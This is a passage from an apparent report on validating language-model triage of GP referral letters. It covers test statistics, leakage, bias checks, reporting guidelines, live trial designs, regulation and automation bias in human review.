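With the simple prompt, larger and more expensive models tended to do better. The advanced prompt added examples of diseases for most of the categories and told the models to reason step by step. It helped the weaker models most, and the variance in accuracy between models fell from 0.014 to 0.003 (a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points falling to about 5).

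The evidence doesn't firmly support Roberts's conclusion that the advanced prompt "severed the link" between a model's cost and its accuracy. The correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.11 with the advanced prompt, but the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from −0.35 to 0.53, so a correlation of 0.42 is still possible. A hospital shouldn't choose a cheap model on this evidence alone, but it could reasonably include one in its own test.

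### How much 18 out of 20 proves

If a model answers 18 of 20 referrals correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. A model with a true accuracy of 68% would still score 18 or more in about one in 40 such tests. The result is therefore consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 1% to nearly a third.

Picking the best of 23 models inflates the score further. If every model had a true accuracy of 75%, each would have about a 9% chance of getting at least 18 right, so on average about two of the 23 would do so by luck. A hospital that wants to use a top-scoring model should test it again on new letters.

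The scoring was also lenient, because it accepted two categories in 8 of the 20 cases. A model that guessed at random among the five categories would average 5.6 correct answers, compared with 4 if only one category were accepted in each case. Accepting two answers is fair when experts can't separate them, but "urgent" meant a month in this scheme and "semi-urgent" meant three, so the choice could still matter to the patient. A safety case should report the score both with and without the second accepted answers.

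For the same reason, the models' 90% isn't comparable with the 68.3% agreement between pairs of rheumatologists. A fairer comparison would score each rheumatologist against a consensus of the other three, with the same allowance for two answers. Roberts compared the models with published figures on human triage and acknowledged that the study had no human group of its own.

The advanced prompt may also have made these cases easier. In 17 of them, the patient's condition overlapped with one of the prompt's examples. Roberts argues that the examples cannot have given away the answers, because in five cases the closest example pointed to the wrong category. Two patients, for instance, had a suddenly inflamed joint that looked like gout or a similar disease, but the right answer was "emergency" because nobody had ruled out an infection. These five cases are a good test of judgement, but in the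 other 12, matching the disease to an example could have been enough. Real letters about diseases not covered by the examples could be harder.

Under-triage persisted with both prompts, even among models that otherwise did well. Roberts recommends adjusting any live system towards over-triage, auditing its under-triage continuously and having clinicians review the most urgent categories. The clinicians' review would mostly catch over-triage, because urgent letters the system missed would be in less urgent categories. The audit therefore has to include letters the system marked as routine.

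### A prompt that tells patients to wait

The advanced prompt in Roberts also contains a policy on who should wait. It tells the model to "make patients wait as long as possible" unless the delay threatens their life or a vital organ, and to be "ruthless" in ignoring pain and the psychological or social effects of the disease.

A rule to ignore pain can be defended. Appointments are limited, and a patient whose joints are inflamed may lose more by waiting than one whose pain is worse but whose disease is stable. GPs also differ in how vividly they describe pain, so ignoring it might stop patients from being seen sooner just because their GP wrote a more persuasive letter. But a system that followed this rule perfectly could leave someone with osteoarthritis waiting a year, even if they couldn't sleep or work because of pain.

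The advanced prompt also refers only to death and damage to a vital organ, whereas the rheumatologists' rule was to avoid death or permanent damage. Rheumatoid arthritis can destroy a joint, which isn't usually called a vital organ. The prompt's examples put most poorly controlled inflammatory arthritis in the three-month category. Maarseveen and colleagues write that treatment for rheumatoid arthritis should ideally begin within six weeks of the first symptoms.

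The prompt's phrase "without risking death" also leaves the acceptable risk undefined. Taken literally, it would make almost every letter an emergency, since any wait carries some risk. The model therefore has to apply a threshold that nobody can see, whereas NICE publishes a stool test cut-off for suspected cancer. A safety case should quote the instruction in full, name who approved it and explain why the hospital thinks the resulting waits are acceptable. An accuracy score cannot justify those waits, because a panel that follows the same policy will mark the model's answers as correct.

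### Eye and spine referrals

Two other studies from 2026 also used invented referrals and panels of specialists. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 referrals about the eyelids, tear ducts and eye sockets. Two surgeons had sorted the referrals into four categories, from review within 2 days to review within a year. The models matched the surgeons' category only 24% to 41% of the time, with weighted kappas between 0.47 and 0.61.

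The paper's figures for missed urgent cases contradict each other. One table gives under-triage rates of 2% to 8%. Another groups the two most urgent categories together and reports that the models recognised 52% to 76% of urgent referrals. The second table's percentages imply that there were 71 urgent referrals and that the models missed between 17 and 34 of them. Each miss is an under-triage, so the under-triage rate should be at least 17%.

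Two likely explanations are that the labels "under-triage" and "over-triage" were swapped in the paper, or that "urgent" and "non-urgent" were. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | If under- and over-triage are swapped | If urgent and non-urgent are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent referrals** | 71 | 29 |
| **Missed by ChatGPT 5.5** | 17 (24%) | 3 (10%) |
| **Missed by Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 34 (48%) | 1 (3%) |

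Gemini missed either almost half of the urgent patients or hardly any, and which of the two models is better depends on which explanation is true. The paper's text describes a tendency towards over-triage, which fits the right-hand column. Nobody should use the figures in a safety case until the researchers correct them. Publishing the full table of expert categories against model categories would have made the mistake easy to find.

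*Evaluation of large language models with clinical guidance* (Clackett, Alsusa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Gemini on 120 invented GP requests for MRI scans of the lower back. The models had to accept each request as routine, accept it as urgent or reject it. Two radiologists set the reference answers, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (kappa 0.76). Claude Opus with the most detailed prompt was the most accurate, at 86%. The models took about 10 minutes, compared with 135 for the radiologists.

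Clackett and colleagues also report that every model identified every urgent referral. A safety case needs results like this, but the strength of this one depends on how many urgent referrals there were.

### How many urgent letters a test needs

If a system's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it misses none of *n* urgent letters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest miss rate that is still reasonably possible after a perfect score. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

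Suppose 40 of the 120 MRI requests were urgent and the system found all 40. Its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. If only 12 were urgent and it found all 12, the true rate could be as high as 22%, so "all urgent referrals identified" could describe a system that misses more than one urgent patient in five.

To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of urgent letters, a hospital has to test it on about 300 of them without a single miss. If 5% of letters are urgent, collecting that many takes about 6,000 consecutive letters. Each miss increases the number of urgent letters the test needs.

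| Urgent letters missed | Urgent letters needed to show a rate below 1% | Consecutive letters, if 5% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 299 | About 6,000 |
| **1** | 473 | About 9,500 |
| **2** | 628 | About 12,600 |
| **3** | 773 | About 15,500 |

The hospital should choose the row before the test. If it starts with 299 letters and adds more whenever the system misses one, it gives the system extra chances to pass. A system that misses only 0.5% of urgent letters would have just a 22% chance of passing the shortest test, which allows no misses in 299 letters. A larger test that allows a few misses is less likely to reject a system this good.

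Reading 6,000 letters at two minutes each would take every panel member 200 hours. To save time, the panel could read the whole urgent pile and a random sample of the routine one, then scale up the results from the sample. Taking 300 letters from the urgent pile alone would also be quicker, but it would leave out the urgent letters that staff originally missed. Suppose that the 6,000 letters include 300 urgent ones, of which staff recognised 240 and filed 60 as routine. A system could find all 240, miss all 60 and score 100% on the urgent pile, although its real miss rate was 20%.

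The limit of 1% is only an example. Finding all of about 60 urgent letters would show a miss rate below 5%, which is still much better than the human triage described earlier. But any overall figure can hide poor performance on a rare disease. If 290 of 300 urgent letters concern suspected bowel cancer, the other ten provide very little evidence of how well the model recognises other urgent conditions.

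### What past letters cannot show

Invented letters are useful for testing whether a system makes particular mistakes, but they are a poor guide to how often it will make them. Specialists who write test letters tend to include the facts they would want, which many real GPs leave out. The fall from 0.92 to about 0.6 in Lee's tests suggests how much performance may drop on real records, although the quality of the labels also changed.

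Real letters avoid that problem but may not be a fair selection. If a hospital leaves out letters with missing information, patients who never attended or faxes that its software can't read, it removes many of the cases most likely to go wrong. The hospital should test the system on every letter from a fixed period and count the unreadable ones as failures to triage.

Another danger is leakage, when the model receives information that should be unavailable during the test. An archived letter might have "seen by consultant, book urgently" written in the margin, or include a blood test result that arrived a week after triage. A supplier can also cause leakage by adjusting the prompt to work on the same letters it later uses for the reported test.

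The test cases may even be in a language model's training data. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a 2026 paper on radiology, raises this concern because companies train the models on vast amounts of openly available text. Roberts could not entirely rule this out, and has since put all 20 referrals in a public repository. Other researchers can now check the work, but the cases may also be in the training data of models trained after October 2026. A hospital's own unpublished letters are much less likely to be in training data.

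A test at one hospital partly measures that hospital's habits. Maarseveen and colleagues removed the names of people and places from their letters because a program could otherwise learn that a particular doctor's patients tended to have a particular disease. Their software for predicting which patients would need long-term care still had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.70 at different clinics, and anything below 0.5 is worse than guessing. Roberts warns that the panel's consensus reflects one service's norms. A supplier's results from elsewhere can justify testing the system locally but cannot replace that test.

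### Patient groups and writing styles

A good average can also hide worse results for some patients. None of the ten studies that Lim Fung and colleagues reviewed compared performance between groups of patients. A hospital could check for this by calculating the miss rate separately by age, sex, ethnicity and first language, but small groups would require an impractical number of letters. For a group that makes up 10% of patients, the hospital would need about 60,000 consecutive letters to collect 300 urgent ones from that group.

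A test that changes one detail in a letter requires far fewer cases. Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each emergency record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and kept the clinical facts the same. On a scale where 1 is the most urgent, Claude 3 Haiku's average rating was 2.78 for white men and 2.17 for Native Hawaiian women. Neither sex nor race made a statistically significant difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini. These models are all old now, so the method is more useful than the scores.

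A hospital could do the same with the patient's name, title or address. Age and sex change the likelihood of many diseases, so some differences are legitimate, and clinicians should decide beforehand which changes ought to affect the category. This test misses disparities that only real letters can reveal. For example, if GPs write shorter letters about patients who speak little English, those patients may get worse triage even from a system that ignores names and addresses.

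Writing style needs its own test. In Maarseveen's study, formal greetings such as "collegial regards" were among the 20 terms that best predicted fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The researchers suggest this is because GPs write more politely when they hand over these patients. The pattern was real, but software that relies on it could move a courteous GP's patient down the queue for no medical reason.

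To check for this, the hospital can write the invented letter in several ways with the same facts:

- as four lines of abbreviations;
- as a long and very polite letter;
- with spelling mistakes;
- in the English of someone who learned it late;
- with the GP's worry first, and again with it last.

The category should be the same for every version of the letter. If the model rates the abbreviated version as routine and the long one as urgent, the man's wait depends on how much time his GP had to write.

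### TRIPOD-LLM, STARD-AI and PROBAST+AI

Researchers have developed checklists that make these problems easier to spot. TRIPOD-LLM covers what a study of a language model should report. According to Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, it has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. For a triage test, the most useful ones ask for:

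- the model's name, version and last training date;
- the dates of the oldest and newest text in the test;
- the prompts, and the data used to develop them;
- the number and background of the people who labelled the letters, and how well they agreed;
- the intended user and the amount of human oversight.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a guideline for reporting such studies. STARD-AI suits a test that treats urgency as something to detect and that reports sensitivity and specificity.

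Gaps in reporting make a study impossible to judge, though complete reporting doesn't make it good. Such gaps are common. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to research on kidney disease and found that studies often left out details of the prompts and that few discussed fairness.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge how far they can trust a result. It contains 18 questions about a model's evaluation and 16 about its development. Several apply directly to referral letters.

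| Subject of the question | What to ask about a triage test |
|---|---|
| **Representative data** | Did the test include faxes, short letters and patients who never attended? |
| **Timing of information** | Was everything the model received available at triage? |
| **Independent outcome** | Did the people who set the correct category avoid using the model's input? |
| **Sample size** | Were there enough urgent letters? |
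| **Leakage** | Did the supplier keep the test letters apart from those used to write the prompt? |

A panel cannot provide an independent outcome, because its members read the same letter as the model. This is acceptable if the supplier claims only that the system judges letters as well as specialists do. To claim that the system finds the patients who are really ill, the supplier also needs evidence from outside the letter, such as later diagnoses.

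## Prospective validation, from silent running to trials

The fifth premise of the safety case is that the system judges live letters as well as it judged past ones. Prospective validation tests this on letters as they arrive, under a plan fixed beforehand. It takes longer than testing on an archive, but an archive is tidier than a working clinic. If a GP sends a test result a day after the letter, for example, the archive may hold both, but the system has only the letter at triage.

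### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American company that sells electronic patient record systems, also supplied hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

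Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

For triage, a more relevant figure from the paper is that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. In the other sepsis cases, either the model missed the sepsis or the doctors were already treating it. A letter system can likewise speed up care only for urgent patients whom staff would have put in the wrong queue, so a live test should count those patients separately.

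A drop like this can have several causes, and each could affect letters too. The new hospital's patients may differ from those in the developer's data, or its researchers may define the disease differently. If a sepsis score rises after a doctor has ordered treatment, it looks accurate in the records but is too late to help. Record-keeping also varies between hospitals. A supplier might test its letter system where the referral form has a compulsory box for the stool test, then sell it to a hospital whose GPs mention the result mid-paragraph or leave it out.

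The Michigan analysis needed only the model's scores and patient records, so a hospital could do the same analysis before it lets any alert influence care. The model was already widely used when Wong and colleagues published their analysis.

### Four designs for a live test

A hospital can test a system on live letters in four main ways, which support different claims.

| Design | Who sees the output | Claim it can support | What remains unknown |
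|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent running** | Nobody who acts on it | The system is accurate on today's letters | How staff will respond to it |
| **Supervised live use** | A few trained staff who read every letter | Staff can use it, and no frequent harm appeared early on | Rare harms and the effect on waits |
| **Before-and-after comparison** | All triage staff, after the launch | Waits changed after the launch | Whether the system caused the change |
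| **Randomised trial** | Staff in the clinics that chance selects | The system changed what happened to patients | Very rare harms and the effect of later versions |

In silent running, the hospital sends a copy of each new letter to the system, which stores the category it assigns, the time and the software version. Staff triage the original as usual. A panel later reads a sample of the letters without seeing the system's answer or the staff's. The hospital also learns how many letters fail to reach the system, how often the software stops working and how well it handles current faxes. As long as the hospital saves each answer when the letter arrives, later information can't leak into the test. At 1,000 letters a month, of which 5% are urgent, collecting 300 urgent letters takes about six months.

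Silent running creates an ethical problem when the system marks a letter as suspected cancer but staff have filed it as routine. Leaving that patient in the queue to protect the experiment would be hard to defend. The hospital can appoint a clinician from outside the triage team to read such letters within a day or two and correct any mistakes. This hardly affects the measurement of accuracy, because the system's answer and the original category are already recorded. But the hospital can no longer use the test to show what happens to patients without the system's help.

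In supervised live use, a small number of staff see the system's category but still read every letter. This reveals practical problems that silent running cannot, such as a nurse who takes "semi-urgent" to mean that the attachments can be skipped. Because staff have seen the system's category, their decisions are no longer a fair reference standard. One remedy is to have them record their own category before they see the system's, for a random share of the letters.

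A before-and-after comparison takes little extra work because hospitals already record waiting times, but it is easy to misread. If the average wait falls from 14 weeks to 10 in the year after a clinic installs the software, the clinic may also have hired a nurse or run extra weekend sessions. If the average wait at a similar clinic without the software fell from 15 weeks to 12 over the same period, the software may account for only one week of the improvement. Hospitals also tend to buy such software when their waits are unusually long, and some of those waits would have shortened without it.

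A randomised trial deals with this by randomly choosing who gets the system. If the trial randomises single letters within one clinic, both groups compete for the same appointments. When the software brings 20 patients forward, others wait longer, including some in the comparison group, so the gap between the groups exaggerates the benefit. Randomising whole clinics avoids most of this problem. In one version, called a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually gets the system, in random order.

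### What has been tested on live referrals

Little of this work has been done on referral letters. Lim Fung and colleagues reviewed ten studies and found two with prospective testing. They rated only one system as having reached use in a hospital's workflow.

That system ran at a large public hospital in Santiago, Chile. Chilean law sets maximum waits for certain health problems, and staff read each referral to decide whether it is covered. The software predicted coverage rather than urgency, but the effect of a mistake is similar, because a patient wrongly marked as not covered joins a much slower queue. It checked only referrals that staff had marked as not covered, so it could move patients into the faster queue but never out of it.

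In seven months of voluntary use, the software checked 4,472 referrals, and its result differed from the staff's in 129. The software was right in 87 of these (1.9% of all referrals). Staff had to review only about 18 differences a month to correct about 12 mistakes.

But the 87 corrections don't show how many mislabelled referrals remained, because nobody re-read the ones on which staff and software agreed. In an earlier test against experts' labels, most of the software's errors were failures to recognise covered conditions, so it probably missed some in live use too. The text was also much simpler than a GP's letter. The researchers trained the software's representation of words on Chilean referrals that averaged about five words each.

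The other study took place at an NHS hospital. *Improving triaging from primary care into secondary care* (Wang, 2023) describes software that reads rheumatology letters and blood tests, estimates each patient's chance of inflammatory arthritis and ranks the waiting referrals by that chance, highest first. In a pilot in June and July 2022, the software classified 81% of 88 patients correctly, and clinicians 78%. The difference is about two patients, and each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the pilot can't show which was better.

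Lim Fung and colleagues tested accuracy retrospectively, although they call the study a prospective pilot. GPs had referred the 88 patients in November and December 2021, and the researchers needed letters old enough for the hospital to have recorded a diagnosis. The test also took place at the hospital that supplied the development data.

The pilot's claim about time also calls for caution, because it rests on a small before-and-after comparison. One clinician triaged without the software in June, and another estimate covered triage with it in July. Wang reports that the work could fall from 10 hours a week to 2, but the 2 hours is the researchers' forecast. At about 84 referrals a month, 10 hours a week is roughly half an hour per referral. Some of that time probably went on tasks that sorting the letters would not remove, such as answering GPs.

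NHS Lothian in Scotland has gone further with deployment. NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* describes its three-year project with the consultancy Deloitte, which introduced a language-processing system first in the gastroenterology service. Before automating anything, the project team identified more than 120 possible triage outcomes and found large differences in how clinicians chose between them. If a service simplifies those outcomes while it installs the software, it will be hard to tell later which change helped.

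All this software is either older than today's language models or of a different kind. The recent tests of language models on referrals, including those by Roberts and by Paris and colleagues, used invented cases. Maarseveen and colleagues, who suggest a fast track for probable rheumatoid arthritis, used real Dutch letters, but took them from an archive. Foley and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that nobody had yet systematically reviewed the evidence on the safety of AI for referral documents. No published study appears to have tested a current language model prospectively on GPs' referral letters.

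The closest live study of a language model is *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026). From September 2025 to February 2026, Stanford Health Care in California ran a tool inside its patient records to find surgical patients with complicated medical problems, whom hospital physicians could then manage jointly with the surgeons. The study shows that a hospital can test a language model in its ordinary work within six months. It is weaker evidence about letters, because the tool had patients' hospital records and decided who was suitable for a service, not how long they could wait. The study was also unblinded, so some of the doctors' agreement with the tool may be due to its influence on them.

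Researchers also plan to study AI triage in GP practices that use Patchs, an online service through which patients ask their practice for help. Patchs reads requests written by patients, so the results will be weak evidence about clinical letters. A patient may not know which symptom matters and usually has no test results to quote. But a practice can telephone the patient the same day if a request is unclear, whereas an outpatient clinic that files a letter as routine may have no contact with the patient for months.

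### What a live study should report

Two guidelines set out what published studies of this kind should report. DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022) covers the early stage when clinicians first use a system on real patients. CONSORT-AI (Liu et al., 2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials.

DECIDE-AI focuses on the people using the system. Its reporting items include who the users were, how much training and experience they had, how the system fitted into their work and how often they followed its advice. They also include errors and malfunctions, risks to patients and any changes to the system during the study. If nurses accept 98% of a letter system's categories in both the first week and the tenth, the system could be excellent or the nurses could have stopped checking, so the study also needs to report what they did when the system was wrong.

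Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report the exact version of the software, how staff selected and entered its input, what form its output took and how that output contributed to decisions. They should also explain how they handled poor or missing input and analyse the system's errors. The handling of poor input could substantially change the result of a letter trial. If 8% of letters are faxes that the software can't read, and the researchers drop those letters from both groups, the trial measures the system's effect only on readable letters, although the clinic that uses it will receive both kinds.

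A hospital can use both checklists before a study starts, while it can still arrange for someone to record the missing information. Neither checklist sets a minimum standard for results, so a study can report every item and still show that the system made patients wait longer.

### Should hospitals require a randomised trial?

The argument for requiring a trial before routine use runs as follows.

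1. A hospital should use the system routinely only if it has good evidence that patients will fare no worse than they do now.
2. Accuracy alone does not provide that evidence.
3. Live studies without randomisation can't reliably separate the system's effect from everything else that changes.
4. A randomised trial can do this within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost.
5. Waiting for the trial does less harm than adopting a system that turns out to be bad.

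The statement that patients fare no worse is close to the top claim of the safety case, so anyone who accepts the case should accept that statement too. In the Danish ambulance trial, accurate alerts did not significantly improve the call handlers' performance, which is good evidence that accuracy is not enough.

Without randomisation, it is hard to tell whether the software changed waiting times, because they also depend on staffing, budgets and the season. The causes of individual errors are easier to establish. If a supervised pilot finds that the software drops the second page of every fax, the cause is clear without a trial. Randomisation is most useful for effects that are moderate in size and have many possible explanations.

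#### Rare harms

Critics of requiring a trial argue that the worst harms are too rare for a trial to detect. In the earlier worked example, delay harmed only 1.5 patients per 100,000 letters.

A trial can instead measure something that happens more often and leads to the harm, such as urgent patients in the wrong queue or days from referral to a cancer diagnosis. With 500 urgent letters in each group, a trial that randomised letters would probably detect a fall in under-triage from 20% to 13%. Randomising whole clinics would require more letters, because letters at the same clinic tend to be similar.

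This reply works if longer waits lead to more harm, which is plausible for cancer and well supported for inflammatory arthritis. It fails for a disease such as giant cell arteritis, where a few days matter and a trial might include only a handful of patients. For those diseases, the safety case has to rely on fixed rules and tests with constructed letters, whatever the trial finds.

#### Models that change before the trial ends

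A trial can take years to plan, run and publish, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model. Even reviewing the literature is slow. Lim Fung and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2024 and published their review in April 2026, by which time general language models had largely replaced the kind of software it covered.

Running trials faster is part of the answer. The Stanford study finished in February 2026, and Wang and colleagues posted their paper in March. A trial can also test a whole arrangement, including how staff check the output and the tests each new model must pass before it replaces the old one. The result then applies to the arrangement and can still hold after the model is replaced.

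That answer is only partly convincing. A new model may have the same error rate as the old one but make different mistakes, and staff who have learned to look for missing test results may not notice that the new model confuses patients with their relatives. A trial result therefore loses some of its value each time the model is replaced, especially when staff rely heavily on knowing how the model behaves.

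#### Patients who wait during the trial

The most serious objection to prospective validation is delay, because current triage also makes mistakes. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 urgent letters a year and puts 200 of them in the wrong queue. A good system would misplace 100 and a bad one 300, and nobody yet knows which kind the hospital is considering. The hospital can adopt the system at once or spend a year using it on a random half of the letters.

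If the system is good, the trial year costs 50 patients, because only half of the urgent letters benefit. If it is bad, the trial spares 50 patients in the first year, and then 100 more for each further year that the hospital would have kept the system without noticing the problem. Let *q* be the chance that the system is bad and *n* the number of further years before anyone notices. The trial does less harm overall when

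*q* × (50 + 100*n*) > (1 − *q*) × 50, which simplifies to *q* > 0.5 / (1 + *n*).

If a bad system would go unnoticed for four more years (*n* = 4), the trial is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad system is above 10%. If monitoring would expose the problem by the end of the first year (*n* = 0), the chance has to be above 50%. This explains why people who trust monitoring see less need for a trial. With letters, though, under-triaged patients are hard to find among the thousands in the routine queue, so *n* could easily be several years. The example assumes that the trial gives the right answer and that a bad system does as much harm as a good one does good, and neither is certain.

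A strict requirement is therefore most reasonable for the reordering and booking versions, where the software's judgement can leave a letter waiting for weeks or cause it to miss human review. For the version that suggests a category to a clinician who reads every letter, silent running followed by supervised use could be enough to begin with. Even then, because hospitals rarely all start on the same day, a group of them could draw lots for the order. They would get most of the benefits of a trial without making anyone wait longer for the system than the rollout would have taken anyway.

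### Staged authorisation

British regulators are considering a route that would let patients benefit from new systems while evidence is still being collected. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body that the MHRA set up in 2025, published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026) compares the proposed staged authorisation to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once real use had shown that it was safe and performed well.

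According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the early stages could take place at healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and a plan for gathering evidence.

| Stage | Letters | Human role | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Typed adult bowel referrals at two hospitals | Clinicians triage without seeing the output | Under-triage below an agreed limit |
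| **2** | The same letters | Clinicians see the category but read every letter | No increase in urgent patients in the wrong queue |
| **3** | More hospitals, and scanned letters | Clinicians read every letter the system calls urgent and a sample of the rest | Comparison with hospitals that have not started |

This plan is invented, and its last stage shows a weakness in the learner-driver comparison. An instructor with a second brake pedal can prevent a crash, so a clean record during lessons partly reflects the instructor's driving. Similarly, stage 2 results may be good because clinicians corrected the system's mistakes, and the hospital removes much of that correction at stage 3. Before stage 3, the hospital should use the system's original proposals to calculate how many urgent patients would have waited too long if nobody had intervened.

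The Commission also criticises the way many AI products now reach hospitals, with manufacturers themselves declaring their software to be class I. HTN reports the Commission's view that this leaves limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. Some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before use. The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that addresses the known limitations of self-declared class I.

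Staged authorisation depends on this second reform. A supplier that can currently certify its own letter software as class I has little reason to volunteer for two years of supervision. Unless the MHRA changes the classification rules, the companies most willing to accept supervision may be those whose products already face independent checks.

There is some public support for asking more of suppliers. HTN reports that 61% of respondents in research the MHRA published earlier in the year thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. The Health Foundation's chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, welcomed the report but said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely. Capacity is a practical concern for stage 1, which requires someone to read several thousand letters a second time. HSSIB's *Our response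 to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from England's health safety investigator, welcomes a recommendation that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors in design and testing. Supervised live use is a natural time to apply such guidance, because staff first see the screen then.

The government's reply of 6 October, MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), accepts all 44 recommendations, but its commitments on staging are looser than that suggests. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government will "explore" staged pathways and publish a full implementation plan by spring 2027. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) adds that the MHRA will begin consulting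 in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. The MHRA also promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to a device after approval.

A supplier therefore can't yet apply for staged authorisation of a letter system, but a hospital can still write the stages into its own contract, along with the evidence required at each stage and the result that would return the system to silent running.

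## Human review as a safeguard

The sixth premise of the safety case is that staff catch the errors the system still makes. A supplier's short description of this safeguard, such as "a clinician reviews the output", could refer to at least three arrangements.

- *Full reading:* the clinician reads every letter and its attachments, with the system's category beside them.
- *Summary reading:* the clinician reads the system's summary and category for every patient, and opens the letter only if something looks odd.
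- *Urgent-only reading:* the clinician reads the letters that the system marks as urgent, and a clerk books the rest.

The table shows which errors a careful clinician could catch in the invented letter.

| What the system does | Full reading | Summary reading | Urgent-only reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Omits the result of 46, answers "routine"** | Yes | No | No |
| **Lists the 46, answers "routine"** | Yes | Yes | No |
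| **Invents weight loss, answers "urgent"** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Gives him his sister's cancer, answers "urgent"** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Never receives the page with the result, answers "routine"** | Only from the original file | No | No |

A clinician who reads only the letters that the system marks as urgent will never see under-triage, meaning urgent letters that it marked as routine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters are urgent, and the system marks 75 as urgent, including 40 of those 50. The clinician downgrades the 35 that are not urgent, but ten urgent patients stay on the routine list. The hospital's record of corrections contains 35 cases of over-triage and none of under-triage. A supplier who adjusted the system to fit that record would make it mark fewer letters as urgent, so it would probably miss more urgent patients.

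Reviewing only 75 of 1,000 letters is tempting because it saves so much time. At two minutes a letter, it takes two and a half hours, while reading all 1,000 takes 33 hours.

It is easy to accidentally recommend a form of human review that misses patients whose urgency the model underestimates. In *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a simulation of outpatient queues, a language model rated one critical patient as medium. The paper recommends that a senior nurse confirm every "critical" and "high" decision, but that nurse would not have seen this patient. The paper also recommends an alert for long waits and regular audits, which might have helped.

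### Experiments on automation bias

Full reading of the letters is an effective safeguard only if clinicians disagree with the system when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them less likely to do so.

The most direct test of human review is a randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. They also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often (76.1%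 against 90.5%).

If these scores cover all six cases, the drop on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so a triage screen that shows the category to everyone could have a stronger effect.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 American primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The simulation is closer to triage because two of the errors concerned urgency. One reply missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and another treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 65% of the doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, so a staff survey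 is a poor way to find out whether review works.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 doctors who answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The more relevant result for a safety case is that doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) where they had been right and the model was wrong. The study had no randomised comparison group, so some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

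*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower figure. In this experiment, medical experts estimated from tissue images whether a value was above or below 25%, and they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). However, the 560 include assessments where the advice was right and so could not have misled anyone. Calculated the same way, the dermatology figure would be about 2% (17 of 736). A supplier who quotes a rate of automation bias should therefore also state how many cases the system got wrong.

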